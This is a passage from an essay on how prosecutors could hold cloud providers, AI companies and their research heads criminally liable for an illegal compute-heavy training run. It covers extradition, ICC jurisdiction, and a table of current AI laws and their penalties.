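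The same difference matters even more for the cloud provider, whose purpose was obviously to make money by renting out chips. The provider also might not have known what the customer was using them for. The run used about 3.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $7 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. An order of that size would be unremarkable for a large provider. Its records would show heavy use, but not necessarily whether the customer was training a new model or running an existing one. As in the trial of Frans van Anraat, who sold chemicals to Iraq, the case would depend on what the supplier knew.

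A statute could make the prosecutor's task much simpler by requiring providers to ask every large customer what it will use the chips for. Failing to ask would be a separate offence, and prosecutors could use a customer's lie as evidence against it.

### When to charge the company

Sometimes no single person knows enough to be guilty. One manager might know how many chips the company used, another how long the run lasted, and a third that two apparently separate runs trained the same model. Coco calls this the "problem of many hands". In 1987 an American appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England by a jury that had been told a company's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know. Not every court accepts this reasoning, but it suits a compute offence well.

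*Corporate Accountability for Severe and Systematic Human Rights Violations* argues for a related idea, organisational fault. A court would examine the company's policies, procedures and checks, and treat a serious failure in them as evidence of the company's guilt, rather than look for one guilty employee and attribute that person's intention to the company. In the invented case, the court might ask why nobody had to add up the FLOP before the chips started running.

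The article argues that states should amend the Rome Statute so that the ICC can try companies. It says that drafters left companies out in 1998 mainly for practical reasons, such as lack of time and differences between national laws, and that many more countries now recognise corporate crime. But the amendment would have to overcome opposition from governments that are currently trying to limit the court's powers, so national courts are a more realistic place to charge an AI company.

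A prosecutor could charge both the company and the research head, and in this case probably should. The company made the profit and may have ignored its own safeguards, while he knew the size of the run and could have refused to order it. If his emails showed that he believed a false total someone else gave him, the case against him would fail, but the prosecutor might still be able to convict the company.

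### The research head abroad

A developer who moves to another country is still liable for an earlier offence, and the invoices and logs stay behind. But a prosecutor needs a way to bring the developer to court, and the three treaty designs produce different results on this point.

Under a state-only treaty, other members could demand that his former country stop the company and prevent further runs. Only his former country's law determines whether he is a criminal. If it fines only companies, he faces no personal penalty. If it makes exceeding the limit a crime, his former country can ask his new one to extradite him, but the treaty does not oblige the new country to agree. Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. Extradition also usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries, and a state that stayed out of the treaty is unlikely to have made it one.

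The MIRI draft, a state-only treaty, would put pressure on the new country in another way, by requiring members to refuse almost all sales of AI chips to states outside the treaty. If the country could not make or smuggle chips, the research head might be free but have no chips to train a model on.

If the treaty followed the torture convention, every member state he entered would have to extradite or prosecute him. The non-party state would have no such duty, so he could live there safely, but he would risk arrest if he attended a conference in Paris or changed planes in Tokyo, if France and Japan had joined. Governments could circulate his name through Interpol, although each country decides for itself whether to arrest someone on an Interpol notice.

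Some countries, including France and Italy, can try a person who has fled. American federal courts generally cannot begin a trial without the defendant, but the time limit for bringing charges does not run while he is a fugitive. This lasting risk of prosecution might matter a lot to AI researchers, because they work internationally and many would dislike having to stay in one country for life.

An international court would have jurisdiction if states added the offence to its statute and the relevant countries accepted the change. It would keep that jurisdiction even if the developer moved abroad. But a non-party state has no general duty to hand him over, and the ICC cannot hold a full trial without the accused. In 2025 it confirmed charges against Joseph Kony, the Ugandan rebel leader, in his absence, but his trial cannot begin until he is in custody.

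At present the ICC could not charge anyone for the run itself. Its prosecutor's office published a policy on cyber-enabled crimes in December 2025. The American Society of International Law describes the policy as the first major response of this kind by an international prosecutor. In it, the office recognises that AI could facilitate international crimes and that investigators need to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility. But the policy covers only crimes already in the Rome Statute, according to Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes*.

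Wilmshurst (2026) writes that a crime is a crime "whether committed using a gun or a computer". So if a government used the company's model to select members of an ethnic group for detention, the research head could in principle face charges for assisting persecution. The prosecutor would have to prove the persecution, his contribution to it, and the required mental element, whatever the size of the training run.

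The policy may also affect cloud providers. The prosecutor's office is prepared to pursue people who facilitate such crimes as well as those who commit them, according to The Filipino Times' *ICC launches new policy to prosecute cyber-enabled international crimes*. But the policy cannot change the statute, whose purpose requirement would still protect a provider's managers who merely rented out chips.

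### What AI laws punish now

The size of the hypothetical training run would not make it a crime under any major AI law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the size of this run, poses "systemic risk", and it imposes extra duties on the developer. California's and New York's main laws on advanced AI apply above 10²⁶ FLOP, twenty times the run's size. All three laws regulate how companies develop and release such models but do not forbid training them.

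Their penalties are also financial. The table adds laws and bills from 2025 and 2026 that include prison terms for developers or could lead to criminal penalties.

| Law or bill | Conduct it punishes | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Breaches by developers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Power to fine these developers began in August 2026 |
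| California, SB 53 | Failing to publish or follow a safety framework, or to report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Breaches of similar safety and reporting duties | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Italy, Law 132 of 2025 | Omitting safety measures for AI, where this endangers life or national security | For the government to set | In force, but the offence needs a further decree |
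| United Kingdom, Crime and Policing Bill | Making or supplying AI tools designed to create images of child sexual abuse | 5 years in prison | Introduced in February 2025 |
| US Senate, S. 321 | Exporting AI technology to China or importing it from there | 20 years in prison | Introduced in January 2025 |
| Tennessee, SB 1493 | Knowingly training AI for a list of prohibited uses | 60 years in prison | Introduced in December 2025 |

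The table gives only the date of introduction for the last three. Legislators may have amended, passed or dropped them since, so anyone relying on one should check the official record first.

Italy's law comes closest to a general offence of dangerous AI development. It requires the government to create crimes that people can commit intentionally or negligently. The negligent form would cover a developer who sincerely but unreasonably believed a system was safe. But the danger must be concrete, so a prosecutor would have trouble showing that a training run had endangered anyone if the model had never left the company's computers.

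The Tennessee bill would punish the act of training an AI, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that a chatbot hurt anybody. As introduced, the bill made it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to encourage suicide or murder, "provide emotional support" or act as a companion. In Tennessee, a first offender convicted of a Class A felony typically faces 15 to 25 years in prison. The bill gave 1 July 2026 as its starting date, but that alone does not show that it became law.

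Its wording would cause the same problem as MIRI's clause on restricted research. Developers train a general chatbot on human conversations, some of them comforting, and they know that people will talk to it about their problems. A prosecutor could argue that they knowingly trained it to provide emotional support. The developers could answer that they trained it to be helpful in general. A jury would have to decide between these descriptions, and a conviction would carry at least 15 years in prison.
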